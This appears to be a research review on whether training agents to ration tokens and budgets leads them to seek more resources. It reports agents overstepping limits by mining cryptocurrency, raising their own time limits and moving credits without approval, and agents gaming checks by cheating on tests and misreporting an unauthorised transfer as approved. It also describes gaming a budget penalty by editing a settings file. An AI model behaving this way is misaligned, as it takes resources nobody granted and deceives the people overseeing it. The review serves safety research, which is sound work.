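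By this measure, context anxiety accounted for 73.4% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 66.3% of DeepSeek R1's, but only 10.7% of Sonnet 4.5's. Sonnet 3.7 is on none of Anthropic's lists of models that receive usage messages, and DeepSeek R1 comes from another company. So a model can give up over length without receiving the messages, and Sonnet 4.5, which did receive them, gave up for this reason much less often than Sonnet 3.7.

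Some of the refusals were correct, though. A Claude model needs about 25 tokens per move, so the 4,095 moves of a 12-disk puzzle take about 102,000 tokens, but its output limit was 64,000. DeepSeek R1 needs about 13 tokens per move. Its answer would take 53,000 of its 60,000 tokens and leave less than 7,000 for reasoning, if reasoning counts towards the same limit. There was clearly enough room only on smaller puzzles. With ten disks, for example, a Claude model needs about 26,000 tokens.

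Igbinedion and colleagues argue that models give up because they overestimate how many tokens they need. After each attempt, the researchers showed the model its answer and asked it to count the tokens. The models' counts were about 24% too high when their reasoning had included a statement about length and 19% too low when it hadn't. But a model that miscounts the tokens in a finished answer could still be good at forecasting how many an answer will take.

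Attempts that included statements about length were 15.3 percentage points less accurate, after adjusting for the model and the size of the puzzle, and correct answers were 54% longer. This doesn't prove that concern about length caused the errors, because a model may also mention length when an attempt is already going badly. Compared with the consensus of three human readers, the automatic judges that detected these statements wrongly flagged about 21% of the traces without one and missed 20% of the traces with one.

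In the most useful experiment for explaining the behaviour, Igbinedion and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to imitate the reasoning from correct attempts that contained no statements about length. They trained it only on puzzles with an even number of disks and tested it on puzzles with an odd number. The rate of detected statements about length fell from 28% to 12% with five disks and from 63% to 34% with seven.

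With five disks, the model's accuracy rose from 76.7% to 83.3%, or two more puzzles out of 30. A version that imitated all correct attempts, including those with statements about length, scored 46.7%. A model can therefore pick up or lose this habit from the examples it imitates, without any reward for saving tokens.

### A pattern inside the model

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied the internal activity of Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write short stories about characters who felt it. They then recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories and extracted a typical pattern for each emotion. This let them measure how strongly a pattern appeared while the model worked, and strengthen or weaken it.

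During one coding session, the model remarked that it was at 501,000 tokens and had to be efficient. At that point, the pattern for "desperate" strengthened and the one for "happy" weakened. If the session had a window of a million tokens, about half of it was still free.

The "desperate" pattern can change what the model does. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model programming tasks whose tests it couldn't pass honestly. It cheated in about 5% of attempts when they weakened the pattern and about 70% when they strengthened it. The same mechanism might lead the model to take shortcuts when it reads that few tokens remain. But the researchers didn't test this, and one transcript can't show that the pattern makes the model stop early. The researchers also stress that these patterns don't imply any subjective experience.

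### Where the habit could come from

Four causes could explain why Sonnet 4.5 stopped early: worse performance in long contexts, imitation of human writing about deadlines, direct training on the usage messages, and training on final results with a limited window. More than one may have contributed.

Models perform worse as their context windows fill. The engineer at Anthropic treats this as a separate problem from early stopping, but a context reset relieves both, so the success of resets doesn't distinguish them. Cognition's larger window does distinguish them, because it changed the stated limit without shortening the conversations. If poor performance in long contexts had caused the early stopping, the model should have kept stopping early.

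An informal test of Sonnet 4.5 also suggests that a full context window isn't enough to cause problems. *Does Claude get desperate when it's running out of tokens?* (2026), a newsletter article, reports 250 requests across five small tasks. Adding 150,000 tokens of irrelevant text caused no errors. Adding earlier exchanges about coding caused errors only when the model had to write code from a specification. On that task, its success rate fell to 10% after 15 exchanges and to zero after 25.

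In the same test, telling the model that it had about 500 tokens left made its plans 35% shorter relative to its code, and every answer was still correct. Nothing enforced the limit, so the model was responding to the statement alone. The test included only five or ten attempts per task in each condition, scored by matching patterns in the text. It also used single questions, whereas Cognition saw the behaviour in long sessions with tools.

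Imitation of human writing could explain why a low number makes the model hurry. People who are running out of time finish what they can and write a note for whoever takes over, and pretraining data includes many descriptions of this. Sofroniew and colleagues think that Sonnet 4.5's emotion patterns also came largely from pretraining. The refusals by Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek R1 are consistent with this explanation too, since neither model had a running count.

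But earlier Claude models learned from human writing too, and Cognition first saw the behaviour in Sonnet 4.5. Human writing is also an unlikely source for a habit as specific as making fewer parallel tool calls when the context window is nearly full. If imitation played a part, the usage messages probably triggered it.

Direct training on the messages has the clearest support, because Anthropic wrote in October 2025 that it had trained Claude to use them. Cognition independently suspected, from the model's behaviour, that training had taught it to take notes and to anticipate how many tokens its tool calls would produce. Anthropic did not specify in that statement what the training rewarded. The training might have used examples of well-paced work, or shown the messages during tasks and scored only the final results. Anthropic's stated aim was persistence, so the early stopping would be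 a side effect.

Training on final results could produce that side effect if running out of space ended the attempt with no reward. Suppose the coding agent has a patch that will pass the tests 70% of the time, and one more round of checking would raise this to 80%. If there is a chance p that the extra round overflows the window, the agent should continue only when

(1 − p) × 0.80 > 0.70

which means that p must be below 12.5%. An agent that is unsure how much output the next command will produce should therefore stop while it still has some room. In Devin, however, the harness can compact the conversation when space runs short. Overflowing the window no longer ends the attempt, so an agent that keeps the same safety margin gives up ten percentage points for nothing.

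This would explain why Sonnet 4.5 stopped before its context window was full and why it became cautious about parallel calls. It would also explain the change in Opus 4.5 if Anthropic trained that model in a harness with compaction, as other developers now do, because stopping early would have lowered its reward. Anthropic's documentation doesn't describe the harness, window sizes or rewards it used for either model, so this explanation is a guess.

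## Is learned rationing a narrow skill or an instrumental disposition?

Sonnet 4.5's early finishes look like a habit that training tied to one running count. The same training could also have taught the model to value resources in general, which might lead it to seek more than its user gave it.

The argument for expecting the broader outcome has four steps:

1. More resources help with almost any goal.
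2. Training on many long tasks therefore rewards agents for valuing resources.
3. The agent learns this as one general policy that covers turns, tokens and money alike.
4. The agent then applies the policy to resources it never had to budget in training, and to new ways of getting them.

### Why almost any agent would want more

The claim about goals predates language-model agents. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) predicted that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", tendencies that appear unless something explicitly counteracts them. His example is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) points out that the robot needs computing power to choose its moves and could use money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to get more of both, if necessary by breaking into computers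 or robbing banks. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Self-Aware Systems, 2016) condenses the argument to the claim that the robot should try to get more resources if they help it play better chess.

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) generalised the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues as a means to another goal. According to the thesis, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue a few such goals, including staying in operation and acquiring resources, because doing so makes success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations.

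Both authors distinguish using resources well from acquiring them. Under Omohundro's "resource balance principle", an agent uses a resource well when the next unit would do equal good wherever the agent could spend it. Suppose 5,000 more tokens of testing would raise the coding agent's chance of success by four percentage points, and 5,000 more tokens of reading would raise it by one. The agent should then move tokens from reading to testing until the two gains are equal. An agent could ration perfectly in this way without ever considering a larger allowance.

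Acquiring resources also takes effort, and Bostrom accepts that an agent with no easy way to get them may often find it not worth the trouble. But he adds that even an agent with a very modest goal keeps some incentive to acquire them. An agent that only wants to make 32 paperclips could use spare resources to keep checking its count, as long as checking has no drawback. The coding agent is in a similar position when it has 30 steps for an easy bug, because the gain from one more step is so small that almost any drawback would outweigh it.

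An agent that cared only about making as few tool calls as possible would have no incentive to seek a larger allowance of calls, and a strong enough efficiency reward could push an agent toward that goal.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, doubts that instrumental convergence is as broad as Bostrom suggests. He uses decision theory to ask what a rational agent with random desires would tend to choose. He finds that it would favour choices that leave less to chance and that keep its desires as they are, but he gives no better than even odds that it would choose to acquire resources. One reply is that his models contain no action like gathering resources now for later use, which is where the advantage ought to appear. Keeping some of an allowance spare is also one way to leave less to chance, which his agent would favour.

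### What the theorems on power prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of the argument into mathematics. They start with a Markov decision process that has a finite number of states and actions but no reward yet, then ask what the best policy looks like under many different rewards. They define the power of a state s as how well an agent can do from there, averaged over possible goals:

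POWER(s) = (1 − γ) ÷ γ × the average, over reward functions R, of [best total reward from s under R − R(s)]

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and the factor in front converts total reward into reward per step. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot control its current state.

Suppose an agent can go left to a final state, where it stays for good, or right to a junction, where it can choose between two other final states. If every state's reward is a random number from 0 to 1, the left state has a power of 1/2 and the junction has a power of 2/3, because the best of two random draws averages 2/3.

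The theorems identify which action is best for "most" reward functions, and Turner and colleagues define "most" by counting the ways to arrange rewards across states. For example, three rewards, such as 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, can be assigned to the three final states in six possible orders. The highest reward is on the right in four of them and on the left in two, so an agent seeking the best long-run average reward should go right in most cases. Now suppose the options after one action include a relabelled copy of the options after another. Turner and colleagues prove, under certain conditions on the layout of the environment, that at least as many arrangements of the rewards favour the first action as favour the second.

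Being shut down usually leaves an agent with only one final state, so most reward functions favour avoiding it. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who dies reaches only the "game over" screen, while a player who survives can reach thousands of other outcomes. A larger allowance of turns similarly gives an agent more options, since every plan that fits in seven turns also fits in eight.

The result is weaker evidence about a particular trained agent than the paper's title might suggest. It counts every arrangement of rewards equally, but developers choose rewards deliberately, and an agent trained to pass tests has only one of those arrangements. For that reward, the bug-fixing example shows directly how much an extra step is worth.

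An action that leads to greater power also isn't always the best choice. In one counterexample by Turner and colleagues, one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and the alternative leads to a state with a power of 2/3. The first move has only a one-in-three chance of being optimal, because it is a detour for most goals. Asking for more turns can likewise be a detour if the agent could finish the job in the time it takes to ask.

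The most serious objection is that the theorems describe optimal policies, and the policies of trained models may not be optimal. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal and that most real tasks hide part of their state from the agent, though they expect the main conclusions to generalise. Their appendix gives an example where the difference matters. From one state, the agent can easily reach two outcomes. From another it can reach three, but two of those each require one particular action out of an astronomical number. The second state formally has more power, but an agent that learns by trial and error would almost certainly never find those two actions, so the first state is more useful to it.

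Trial and error might likewise never lead a coding agent to an obscure command that raises its turn limit, but its language model may have learned about the command in pretraining.

### A limit that never moves

The claim that training rewards agents for valuing resources holds only if budgets are tight enough to constrain agents. When the limit is generous, careful spending does little to increase an agent's reward, as the earlier experiments showed. Even with a tight budget, training may reward careful use of resources without rewarding the acquisition of more.

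In the experiments by Lamb and colleagues, the total budget is fixed for the whole episode, so no action can increase it. In AnySearch, the method of Sun and colleagues, an agent with no budget left can reason and answer but can't search. Neither kind of training could reinforce getting more budget, because the agent has no way to get it.

A fixed limit can even teach an agent not to ask for more steps. In the bug-fixing example, an agent with two steps left has a 64% chance of success. If it uses one of them on a request nobody can grant, its chance falls to 40%, so training would make the request less likely.

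The calculation changes when the limit can move. Suppose the request still costs one step but adds two when it works, which raises the chance of success to 95%. If it works with probability q, it is worth making when

0.95q + 0.40(1 − q) > 0.64

which means that q must be above about 44%. So a reward that taught careful spending under a fixed limit would also favour enlarging the budget as soon as an environment allowed it.

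That reply shows what further training would reinforce, but not what the agent would do the first time it could raise its limit. The agent may have learned only a set of responses, such as "with two steps left, try the quick fix". It would then have no reason to seek a third step, because it wouldn't have learned that three steps are better than two. An agent that plans by comparing possible outcomes could recognise that a higher limit would be useful even if it had never been rewarded for raising one. Language models can make such plans in words, and they have learned from pretraining that limits are often just numbers in a settings file.

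Some training already allows an agent to expand its own resources. The Context-Folding agent learned to gain extra context by opening branches, and it opened far more of them when its developers gave it a larger task and removed the limit on their number. This doesn't show whether it would use a method its developers had forbidden.

### One policy or many habits

An agent could learn to ration several resources through separate habits, each useful for only one resource. For example, combining API calls saves only steps, and writing less may save only tokens. If training instead teaches the agent to compare how much of a resource it has left with how much it still needs, the agent may also ration money or disk space, because the same comparison applies to them.

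Lamb and colleagues trained a separate policy for each resource, so their agents had no reason to learn one rule for all of them. They suggest that future agents could manage several resources in the same episode, with budgets that change partway through. This would make a shared rule more useful, because learning a separate response for every combination of resources and budgets would be much harder. However, a large model might still learn many separate habits instead of a shared rule.

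Comparing allowance with need may also be the hardest part to transfer to a new task. When Lin and colleagues took forecasters trained on either a box puzzle or web searches and tested them on the other task, the models lost most of their skill at predicting how much more they would spend.

### When a habit outlasts its purpose

Goal misgeneralisation is one way a learned habit can become more general than the agent's designers intended. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) describes it as an agent earning a high reward in training, then a low one in a new environment while still acting competently. The agent behaves as though it has a goal other than the intended one. This requires either training environments that are too similar or a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but not later.

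*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested the idea on Procgen, a collection of games with widely varied, program-generated levels meant to teach agents skills that generalise. The agents still failed when the researchers slightly modified the games. More varied training could reduce the problem by helping agents tell the real reward from its substitutes.

Lamb and colleagues vary the size of the budget, as does BudgetMix, so an agent can't learn a single routine for a single limit. But the number the agent sees always determines its reward. The goals "finish before the counter reaches zero", "don't run out of something I need" and "do what the user asked" therefore all lead to the same behaviour, however many different budgets the agent meets. They lead to different behaviour only when something else changes, for example when the harness can restore context space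 through compaction.

A few exceptional training episodes may not be enough to distinguish a narrow rationing skill from an instrumental disposition. Suppose the user lifts the limit in one episode out of 1,000, and an agent that hurries anyway loses 20 percentage points of success in that episode. Its average success rate falls by only 0.02 points, too little for training to correct. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines an alternative based on regret, the gap between a policy and the best possible policy in the same environment. Minimax training tries to minimize the largest expected gap, so the 20-point loss counts in full even though the episode is rare.

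The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the maximum expected regret. In gridworld experiments, goal misgeneralisation occurred when agents were trained on randomly drawn environments, which is similar to training them with random budgets. Existing regret-based methods were less prone to it, though they didn't always find the minimax regret policy.

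*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a new setting, from capability misgeneralisation, in which it becomes incompetent there. If an agent stops early because it has miscounted its tokens, a better counter will help, but if it counts correctly and has learned to save tokens for their own sake, a better counter will only help it save more precisely. The paper warns more generally that improving an agent's model of the world can make goal misgeneralisation worse, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

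Saving for its own sake is also different from an instrumental disposition. An agent that valued tokens only as a means would use them freely once it knew leftover tokens were worthless. So hoarding tokens that can't be carried over to another task suggests a misplaced habit more than a general strategy of gathering resources.

### The limit as an instruction

An agent that stays within a stated limit may do so because its user set that limit. If so, the agent would not raise the limit even if it could, and learning to keep within budgets would make it less likely to seek resources without permission.

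By contrast, Omohundro (2009) says in *AGI-08 Talk* that an intelligent system whose goals favour modifying itself will treat any barrier to doing so as a problem to solve. By the same reasoning, an agent would treat a turn limit the same way. But the chess robot in his example has no goal except winning. If an agent also has the goal of keeping to its user's limits, evading a limit would defeat that goal. His definition of a drive allows for this, since a drive operates only when nothing explicitly counteracts it.

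The models that Lamb and colleagues trained often overspent their stated budgets until overspending affected their reward. Gate-Neg, the reward that ranks a failure within budget above a late success, generally produced the highest compliance, and it remained among the most compliant methods on the unfamiliar tasks in ASTRA. An agent trained with Gate-Neg may have acquired a disposition to stay within limits, and a larger penalty could strengthen it.

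The formulas also allow a less reassuring interpretation, because these rewards compare resource use with the budget. An agent can avoid the penalty by using less or, if the environment allows it, by increasing the budget. Suppose it needs 30 steps to solve a task with a budget of 20. It would earn 0 under Gate, and raising the budget to 30 would increase its reward to 1. Under Gate-Neg, the same change would increase its reward from −1 to 1, which is twice the gain.

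No agent in the study could raise its own limit. If one could, the effect of the penalty would depend on how the harness measured overspending. The agent would gain nothing by raising the limit if the harness used the user's original number, but if it used whatever number was in the settings file at the end, the penalty would encourage the agent to raise the limit, even though it seems to forbid this.

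### Predictions that separate the explanations

Narrow skill, instrumental disposition and obedience all predict that an agent will stay within a visible budget like those it trained on. They differ in less familiar conditions:

| Test | Narrow skill | Instrumental disposition | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| A resource that training never budgeted, such as disk space, becomes scarce | No more careful than before training | Rations it | Rations it if the user sets a limit |
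| The budget is far larger than the task needs | May save out of habit | Spends where this helps, and saves only if it can use the savings later | Spends freely within the limit |
| The user withdraws the budget, but the resource can still run out | Stops rationing when the counter disappears | Keeps rationing according to the real supply | Stops rationing, since the user no longer asks for it |
| The user raises the budget in a message, but the counter keeps showing the old one | Follows the counter | Works from the amount it can really use | Follows the message |
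| The agent could obtain more without permission | No more attempts than before training | More attempts, mainly when the budget is tight | Leaves the limit alone, or asks |
| Nothing in the context mentions a budget | Does not ration | Looks for signs of scarcity and responds to them | Does not ration |

These tests need to compare the trained agent with the same model before budget training. Pretraining alone may make a model careful with money, because people are. If a trained agent spends a user's money cautiously, we can attribute this to the training only if the model was less cautious before. A further comparison with an agent rewarded only for success would show whether the budgets caused the change or whether any long-task training would have had the same effect.

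The unfamiliar resource should also require unfamiliar ways of saving. An agent that learned to save steps by combining calls might save a second resource by accident if combining calls also saved that resource. Disk space would be a better choice, because the agent would have to delete or compress files to save it.

Low spending in the tests with an ample budget or no budget isn't enough to identify an instrumental disposition, since an agent that is always brief would also spend little. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to vary how much useful work remained. An agent with an instrumental disposition should spend more when more work would improve the result, while one that is always brief should not.

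The test of unauthorised acquisition is the easiest to get wrong. If the agent has 30 steps to fix an easy bug, all three explanations predict that it will leave the limit alone, so researchers need a budget tight enough for extra steps to matter. They should also put the file that sets the limit where the agent will come across it during normal work, and explicitly forbid the agent to change it. Otherwise an obedient agent could reasonably assume that it has permission because the file is editable. Researchers should count failed attempts as well as successful ones, because an agent may try to raise its limit but lack the skill to do so.

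Evaluations should count requests to the user separately, because obedient agents and agents that value resources may both ask for ten more turns. The two differ in what they do after the user says no.

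## Have agents tried to get more than they were given?

The developers of two research systems have reported agents that took computing power or time they hadn't been given, and several teams have since tested how readily agents do this. Some of these cases are more relevant to rationing than others, since extending a deadline to finish a task is different from gathering money the agent has no use for. We can't learn much about training from either behavior unless we know what the training rewarded.

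### Cryptocurrency mining on the training servers

*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report from an Alibaba-affiliated team, describes the making of ROME, an open model that writes code and works in a terminal. The report briefly recounts an incident in which Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers early one morning. The team suspected a misconfiguration or a break-in, but the violations kept recurring at irregular intervals. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its own logs and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which an agent was calling tools and running code.

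According to the report, the agent opened a remote-access channel to an outside machine and used some of the team's GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was requested in any prompt or needed for the tasks. *Let It Flow* calls these actions "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning.

The account doesn't establish that the agent was gathering resources to help it reach a goal, as that phrase suggests. It includes no transcripts, no count of the episodes and no figures for the reward they earned. ROME's programming tasks come with unit tests, and mining coins doesn't help pass them. A forum post, *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue for instrumental reasons*, claimed that the agent had decided money would help with its task, but commenters objected that the paper describes no such reasoning.

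It isn't clear which model did the mining. The passage mentions reinforcement learning, which suggests it was ROME, but the passage appears in the chapter on preparing data. Stronger models, including Claude and a large Qwen model, produced many of the example runs that ROME first learned from, and one commenter suggested that a stronger model like these did the mining.

Another comment in the thread quotes a follow-up that it attributes to Alibaba. According to the follow-up, a model assigned to investigate abnormal processor use on a server departed from its instructions and simulated a cryptocurrency miner so that there would be a suspicious process to find. If so, the miner was part of a security exercise, which doesn't fit well with the report's claim that the mining diverted GPUs from training and raised costs.

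A commenter on *sfv's Shortform* suggests that the agent installed a malicious software package. A remote-access channel is of little use to an agent already inside the network but very useful to an outsider trying to get in. The logs don't rule this out. They show that the agent started the tool calls that led to the traffic, but one of those calls could have installed the package.

The wider coverage adds no independent check of the paper's claims. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) repeats them, as does the OECD's incident listing, *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), whose summary is marked as AI-generated. The case is a good reason to isolate training servers properly, but it is weak evidence that reinforcement learning taught an agent to value resources, because the mining had no evident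 use for the task and nobody has shown that it earned any reward.

### A longer time limit

The older case is smaller and easier to interpret. *The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a system from the company Sakana AI that uses existing language models to think up research ideas, plan experiments, write papers and review the results. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers. In one, the AI Scientist raised its own time limit from two hours to four.

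Here the extra time served the task, since an experiment that runs out of time produces no result. The system was a pipeline built around models that other companies had already trained, so its runs can't have taught those models to extend limits. Programmers often raise a timeout when a job needs longer, and the models had been trained on a lot of code. A language model can evidently find and change a limit without being trained on that particular limit.

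The account can't show how common this is. Dharna and colleagues chose their cases because they were surprising, so their collection leaves out the runs in which an agent ran into a time limit and shortened its experiment.

### Moving another team's credits

Measuring how often agents try to get more than they were given requires controlled tests. The most relevant is *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), which gave ten models seven office-style jobs in a terminal. Each job has an official procedure and a shortcut, and several of the shortcuts obtain resources. In one job, a cloud service is about to slow down because its team is short of budget. The agent is allowed to scale services back and request an extension, but it can also move credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, the agent has to submit a GPU job before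 a deadline and could use an account with a higher quota than its own.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran eight versions of every job, three times per model, for 1,680 runs in all. They detected shortcuts from the state of the machine afterwards, for example from whether the credits had moved, so the main result doesn't depend on an AI judge's reading of the agent's words. Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. These are the counts for six of the versions, some of them worked out from the published differences:

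| Version of the job | Shortcuts, out of 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route works | 4 |
| Same, but success is described as critical | 4 |
| Rules about the shortcut are vague | 14 |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

In 18 of the 86 runs, the agent had permission to use the shortcut. The two versions that allow it are still informative, because agents used the shortcut far more when it helped. Telling the agent that success was critical made no difference, but blocking the official route raised the count from 4 to 37.

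We would expect this pattern given the value of an extra step. But even when the official route was blocked, agents did not take the shortcut in 173 of 210 runs.

In one of the blocked runs, GLM-5.1 scaled back the cloud services as far as it safely could but was still 500 credits short. It then moved exactly 500 credits from another team and noted that the finance department could reconcile the transfer later. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortfall, reported it and left the job unfinished. GLM-5.1 seems to have been trying only to cover the shortfall, since an agent that wanted a general reserve might have taken more. However, a single transfer is weak evidence either way.

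That sequence was typical. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the logs of all 86 cases and confirmed that in 83 the agent had taken a shortcut to get its task done. In 74 of these it had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened the relevant policy or another document that stated the limit. Some agents then misreported what they had done. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, described one unauthorised transfer as approved by finance.

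It is simpler to explain these results by saying that the agents were trying to finish the job than that they were attached to resources. The three jobs with the most shortcuts, which account for 73 of the 86 cases, were the cloud budget, an analysis on a machine due for shutdown, and a software rollout in which the agent could override a maintenance stop. Overriding the stop gives the agent no resources. The other four jobs, including the one with the high-quota account, produced only 13 cases in 960 runs.

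Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro account for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts. A follow-up blocked the official route in the three jobs above, and the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding the models of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an official way to report the blocked route. Most of the remaining cases involved the cloud budget, where an available transfer tool solved the problem immediately.

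### Taking more than the job needs

Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, looked for agents taking resources that a job doesn't need, which is different from moving credits to cover a shortfall. They put seven models in charge of a Linux machine and gave each ten ordinary maintenance tasks per run, with up to 25 turns per task. They counted an action as power-seeking if it gained resources, evaded oversight or resisted termination beyond what the task required. For example, an agent that has to set up a read-only account for an auditor might also give itself permanent administrator rights.

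An AI judge flagged 51 of the 2,800 tasks, and human reviewers agreed in 40 cases. After correction for the judge's errors, the rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which means Gemini accounted for about 22 of the 40 cases. Azarm and colleagues attribute much of Gemini's behaviour to confusion. It saw the names of later tasks in its queue, guessed what they required and started on them without instructions.

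Acquiring resources was even rarer. The judge's scores for it averaged 0.87% before correction, and GPT-5 mini scored highest, at 3.7%. The category covers network reconnaissance and unnecessary data collection as well as hoarding.

The human reviewers checked only a sample of the tasks that the judge had passed as harmless, so some cases may have gone unnoticed. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, flagged all 40 runs in which Azarm and colleagues explicitly told the same model to gather privileges and persist, but obvious power-seeking is easier to spot than the subtle kind.

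Power-seeking was much more common in long tasks, with a rate of 8.7% in tasks that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% in those that took five or fewer. Agents may try to get more than they were given when a task is going badly. The difference could also arise because an agent that runs more commands has more chances to run one that the judge will flag, and Gemini's confusion may account for part of it.

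A threat to the agent itself produced a milder response. In half the runs, the prompt warned that the agent would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. Claude Opus 4.6 often checked its pass rate and, when it fell short, went back to repair earlier tasks. It said it was doing this to get above the threshold. The repairs used extra turns but improved the work, and Opus never gave itself extra privileges or hid what it was doing.

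Hopman and colleagues (2026) found similarly low rates in *Evaluating and Understanding Scheming Propensity in LLM Agents*. They placed agents in four realistic settings with opportunities to preserve themselves, acquire resources or protect their goals. According to a summary by Elstner, a co-author, agents almost never took these opportunities. The one exception was Gemini 3 Pro Preview, at 3% in a single setting. Prompts written to encourage agency and the pursuit of goals could raise the rates sharply, but instructions copied from real commercial agents rarely did. Anyone who finds high rates should therefore examine the prompt closely before attributing them to training.

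### The same model at sixteen stages of training

All of these tests used finished models, so they can't show whether reinforcement learning made an agent more or less inclined to seek resources. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) instead followed OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model with published copies from many stages of its training. The model learned first by imitating example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning with something close to a pure outcome reward.

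At every stage, the model answered the same 76 prompts from InstrumentalEval, a 2025 benchmark. GPT-4o judged whether each response expressed instrumental reasoning, such as a plan to avoid shutdown.

| Stage | Responses flagged, out of 76 |
|---|---|
| After imitation | 19 |
| After preference training | 29 |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 |
| Final model | 9 |

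The count rose and then fell to less than half its starting value. Most of the rise came before reinforcement learning began. During the first 200 steps, the count varied between 26 and 35, and it was 26 just before the peak, so the peak may be mostly noise. The later fall is more convincing because it continued over several stages. A larger version of the model, with 32 billion parameters, also ended lower, at 22% compared with 36% at the start.

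These results count against the simple prediction that more training on final results steadily produces more instrumental behaviour. They are much weaker evidence about resource-seeking, because none of InstrumentalEval's six categories is about obtaining compute or money. The categories are evading shutdown, breaking into computer systems, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned and deception. The model also only writes about what it would do, so it can describe a plan it would never carry out. An agent can also raise a limit without explaining why, which a test of written responses would miss.

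The judging is also shaky. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of the responses at the peak, barely above chance. Agreement on the final model was 88%, but a judge that flagged nothing would have agreed just as often. Responses also had to end at 1,024 tokens, so if the later versions reasoned at greater length, some of their responses may have stopped before they reached a plan that a judge could flag.

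### When money is the goal

Money-management benchmarks are less useful here than they might seem, because an agent that builds up cash in them is doing what its task asks. In Vending-Bench, for instance, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business and its score depends on how much money it makes. The simulated warehouse that Lin and colleagues used has the same limitation.

Careful spending is just as ambiguous in these settings, since every dollar saved raises the score, whether or not the agent risks running out. A test for a general tendency has to make money a means to some other end. For example, an agent might have $50 to buy data for a report and be able to take more from another project's account. If $50 is enough and the agent takes more anyway, the need to buy data doesn't explain why.

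### The missing comparison

The table grades each of the main cases by the assumptions needed to conclude from it that training taught an agent to acquire resources.

| Case | Did the act help with the task? | Had training rewarded it? | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME's mining | Apparently not | Unknown | Developers' account, without transcripts |
| The AI Scientist's time limit | Yes | Not in these runs | Developers' account |
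| Shortcuts tested by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | Yes, except in one version | Unknown | Outside researchers, from the state of the machine |
| Power-seeking tested by Azarm and colleagues | It could help, but no task required it | Unknown | Outside researchers, from an AI judge with human checks |
| Statements tested by Alparslan and colleagues | The model took no action | Unknown, but tested at each stage | Outside researchers, from AI judges |

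None of these cases links obtaining resources to learned rationing, and neither does the study by Hopman and colleagues. None of the researchers trained an agent to ration and then checked whether it had become more inclined to seek extra resources, so they could not have found a link even if one exists. Sonnet 4.5's context anxiety isn't evidence of a link either, since the model finished early and Cognition didn't report any attempt to enlarge its context window.

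Researchers could run such an experiment using much of what already exists. They could give the cloud-budget job, with the official route blocked, to the untrained model and to the success-only and budget-trained agents from the experiment by Lamb and colleagues, then count how many in each group move another team's credits. Training to ration would have made agents more inclined to take extra resources if the budget-trained agents did this more often than the success-only ones, and would have taught them to respect limits if they did it less often.

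Credits would be a new resource for these agents, so the test would also show how well either lesson generalizes. A model with 9 billion parameters may be too weak to find the transfer tool, in which case a low count would be uninformative. Before running the test, researchers would have to allow the transfer and confirm that every agent can make it.
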